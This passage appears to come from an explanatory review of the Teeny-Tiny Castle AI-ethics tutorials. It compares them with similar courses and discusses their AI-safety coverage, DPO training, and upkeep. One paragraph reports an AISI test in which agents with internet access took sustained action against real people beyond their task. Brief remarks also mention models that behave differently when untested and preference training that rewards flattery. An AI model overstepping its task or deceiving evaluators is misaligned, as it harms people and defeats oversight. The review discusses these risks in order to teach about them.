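The Castle's audience is probably small. On 16 April 2024, the day after the paper appeared online, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, counted 39 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) across all 18 of Corrêa's repositories, so the Castle had at most that many if the count was complete. TeenyTinyLlama, Corrêa's pair of small Brazilian Portuguese language models, had 45 stars by June 2026. But stars are a poor measure of classroom use, because a class of 40 students could open every notebook through Colab without adding a star.

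### Evidence from similar courses

The closest comparison is AITK, a free set of Python libraries and notebooks on how AI works and the ethical problems it raises. *AI Toolkit* (Ho, McErlean and colleagues, 2025) reports that teachers at five US institutions tried it in humanities courses in 2023–24. All five courses used the same introductory notebook, in which students train a small network to recognise digits on a 6-by-6 pixel grid. The students then show the network a checkerboard, which it may confidently label a 4. In a second experiment, they replace the zeros in the training data with random patterns so that the network can learn when an image is not a digit. This works only partly, but the network usually stops mistaking the checkerboard for a number.

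All the students completed their notebooks, with a teacher on hand to help. At Swarthmore College, where a computer scientist and a philosopher co-taught the course, the humanities students coped well with the labs. Some of the computing students found the labs easy and wanted more technical work, which the Castle could provide.

Ho and colleagues also watched 17 people use AITK outside a course, in sessions of up to an hour. Six were novices, six had some experience and five had a lot. About half found the right notebook on the first try, and the rest needed guidance. Some people new to notebooks forgot to run a block of code, so later blocks failed with error messages they couldn't interpret. Several wondered whether they were supposed to understand the code at all.

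In a survey afterwards, 87% agreed they understood their topic better, and everyone said they would recommend AITK. (No whole number of people out of 17 comes to 87%, so one or two probably skipped the question.) These are participants' opinions, collected at the end of a session for which they received a $25 gift card. Ho and colleagues did not test anyone's knowledge before and after, or compare the notebooks with another way of teaching, such as an hour with a textbook. People can feel they understand a topic better and still be unable to apply it to a new case.

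The Castle uses the same format as AITK, so beginners could probably get through its notebooks too if a teacher helped them. Working alone would be harder, because Corrêa wrote for developers, while AITK is meant for people who can't program and includes diagrams of what the network is doing. Developers would be less likely to get stuck on a skipped block of code. But AITK's results don't show whether a developer who finishes a fairness notebook goes on to measure fairness at work, as Corrêa hopes.

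The other useful comparison is a course on the ethics of language technology. *Practising responsibility* (Nissim, Patti and Savoldi, 2025) describes four years of teaching it, first at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands and later also at Pavia and Turin in Italy. The standard version lasts six weeks, with a lecture and a practical seminar each week.

Much of the practical work involves no programming. In one exercise, students label the emotions in a set of texts and see whether they can agree. In another, one student types up the class discussion, and the others consider who owns the transcript and what the typist changed. For the final project, students explain the subject to other people. Some gave presentations in high schools, and others made card games, a podcast or an illustrated children's book.

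Nissim and colleagues call the course a great success, but their evidence is the students' work and comments. Many of the comments come from reflections that students had to submit for assessment, which gave them a reason to be positive. One part of the design has better support. The course paper cites an earlier study by Fiorella and Mayer in which people learned more when they prepared to teach material than when they only studied it.

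So the course offers some support for active learning, but little for learning through code. A teacher using the Castle could borrow the course's best idea by asking students to explain a notebook's result to someone outside the class. To tell a school group why a loan model is unfair, a student has to do more than run the code and copy down the number.

### Coverage of AI safety

In the 2024 paper, Corrêa and colleagues describe AI safety as the search for ways to build AI that benefits humanity, including the study of what could go wrong if systems are not aligned with human values. The *Teeny-Tiny Castle* tutorials cover only part of this. Their index is strong on classifiers and small language models, but it lists nothing on training models from human preferences, testing autonomous agents or detecting deceptive behaviour.

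A recent incident shows why this matters. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and they misused it in a small number of runs. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and, before resuming them, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them.

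The Castle's tutorials on attacks prepare students for a different problem from the one in AISI's test. In the fast gradient sign exercise, a person alters a photograph and the model gives a wrong answer, so the student can measure the damage by counting wrong answers. In AISI's test, the agents' own actions caused the harm. No single answer would have revealed it, so the testers had to follow a long series of actions and judge which ones the task allowed.

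Detecting deception is even harder, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently when nothing indicates that it is being tested. Saliency maps and integrated-gradients scores can help explain a single output, but they are not designed to predict what the model would do in another setting.

Courses aimed at alignment researchers cover more of these topics. ARENA, a training programme based in London, publishes its materials free online. Like the Castle's, they begin with the basics of neural networks. By 2025 they also covered the internal workings of language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the design of tests for models and agents. The Castle's closest material is its tutorial on dissecting a GPT model and its introduction to reinforcement learning. In release v.03, that introduction consisted of two classic toy problems: choosing among slot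 machines with unknown payouts, and crossing a frozen lake without falling in. ARENA has little on fairness metrics, model documentation or energy use, and expects more mathematics and programming from its students.

The Castle's choice of topics is sensible for arguably most developers, who never test a frontier model. They build ordinary applications, such as loan screening or comment moderation, where bias and brittleness are still common faults. A course on deceptive models would be a poor substitute for teaching them to compare error rates between groups. But the topics suit the software of 2022, when Corrêa released the collection, better than much of what developers build today. If a shop connects a language model to its email and refund systems, for example, it has an agent that can send messages and spend money, and its developers need to know how to limit and monitor what the agent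 does.

### Aira and learning from preferences

Corrêa has worked on alignment, but in a separate project called Aira. Aira is a series of chatbots he developed for his doctoral dissertation to help researchers explore the alignment problem. He trained them to follow instructions and then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices between answers.

DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a copy of the original model as a reference point. For one pair, the loss is:

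loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model now gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities the original model gave them. The symbol σ denotes the logistic function, and β controls how closely the model stays to the original.

Before training, the model and the original are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the term in square brackets is 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the term in brackets rises to about 1.39. With β = 0.5, the value of σ is then two-thirds and the loss falls to about 0.41.

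The formula doesn't measure whether the preferred answer is true or safe. If people tend to choose flattering answers over accurate ones, training will make the model more flattering. This would make a good Castle tutorial. Students could train a very small model on a few hundred pairs, reverse some of the preferences, and see how its answers change. The Castle's index doesn't mention Aira, so readers who want to go from classifiers to alignment have to find it on their own.

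### Keeping the notebooks up to date

Corrêa and colleagues warned in 2024 that the practices they recommend and demonstrate are "all bound to become irrelevant" as the field advances. They thought their framework would need constant revision to stay useful, and they doubted that the humanities could keep up with the technology industry.

Some of the material ages well. The conflict between fairness criteria is arithmetic, so it will not go out of date, and the reasoning behind integrated gradients is still sound almost a decade after its publication. The code is more likely to break because it depends on software that other people keep changing.

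The later README of the *Teeny-Tiny Castle* still specifies Python 3.9.13. Python's developers ended security support for version 3.9 in October 2025. Colab now supplies a newer version, so notebooks opened in the browser run on software Corrêa did not write them for. Many may still work, but some probably need repairs. Keras, a neural network library that several tutorials use, is a likely source of trouble. In 2024, TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, adopted a major new version of Keras as its default, and that version cannot open some older saved models in the usual way.

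Corrêa continued to maintain the collection after the last release. For example, the lesson on choosing a model's training settings used the packages Hyperopt and Hyperas in v.03, and now uses KerasTuner. But his last known edits date from 2024, and AI has changed a lot since then.

Corrêa could archive the Castle, as he did TeenyTinyLlama. He made all 47 of that repository's commits, only one of them in the year to June 2026, and had archived it by then. An archived repository stays online, but nobody can change it unless the owner reopens it. Readers could still copy the Castle's notebooks and repair their own versions, as the licence allows, but someone would have to make the repairs and other readers would have to find the repaired copy.

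A taught course has an advantage over a volunteer's repository in staying up to date, because the teacher has to face a class each year, which sets a deadline for revisions and shows when the material no longer works. Nissim and colleagues revised the contents, assignments and final project of their course over its first four years. They introduced the school presentations partly because the release of ChatGPT had made public understanding of language models more urgent.

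### Using the collection in a course

A teacher who tests the chosen notebooks in Colab before class could use much of the Castle today. It would suit an existing computing degree particularly well. Ho and colleagues note that the latest curriculum guidelines from the two main professional bodies in computing include a core unit on the applications and social impact of AI, and suggest three hours of teaching for it. One notebook on fairness and one on adversarial examples would fill most of that time.

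A full course on AI safety would need more:

| Topic | Castle tutorials to use | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Metrics on credit or census data | A discussion of who will act on the predictions |
| Explanations | Saliency maps, integrated gradients | A check with randomised model weights |
| Attacks and defences | Fast gradient sign method, adversarial training | A stronger attack that takes several steps |
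| Learning from preferences | Text generation with GPT, as preparation | A small DPO exercise |
| Autonomous agents | Introduction to reinforcement learning, as background | An agent with fake accounts and a log of its actions |
| Deceptive behaviour | None | A comparison of a model's behaviour with and without signs of a test |

For the agent exercise, students could just give a language model a fake inbox, a simple task and a short list of forbidden actions, with no connection to the internet. They would read the log to see whether the model broke a rule, and decide which actions should require a person's approval. This would introduce the same basic precautions that AISI adopted, at very little risk.

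The Swarthmore course is a good model for combining code with discussion. Its teachers paired a notebook on categorising faces with chapters on classification and emotion from Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*. A teacher could do the same with the Castle's tutorial on celebrity photographs. The teacher could also usefully give students an unfamiliar case before the course and another some weeks after it, and ask which fairness measure they would choose and why. Results from even one class would be better evidence about the Castle than any that exists now.

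A course for Portuguese-speaking students would need further changes. A teacher could start with the four notebooks that v.03 offered in Portuguese, but their code dates from 2022 and would need checking. Translating the other notebooks would help, though some examples, such as the census and COMPAS data, would still be American. A course in Brazil should replace at least one of these datasets with local data and use Brazilian laws on discrimination and data protection. Corrêa and colleagues have already included these laws in their impact surveys. In the lessons on language models, students could use TeenyTinyLlama to examine text generation in Portuguese. Its design differs from GPT's, so the teacher would have to adapt the code used to inspect the model's internals.
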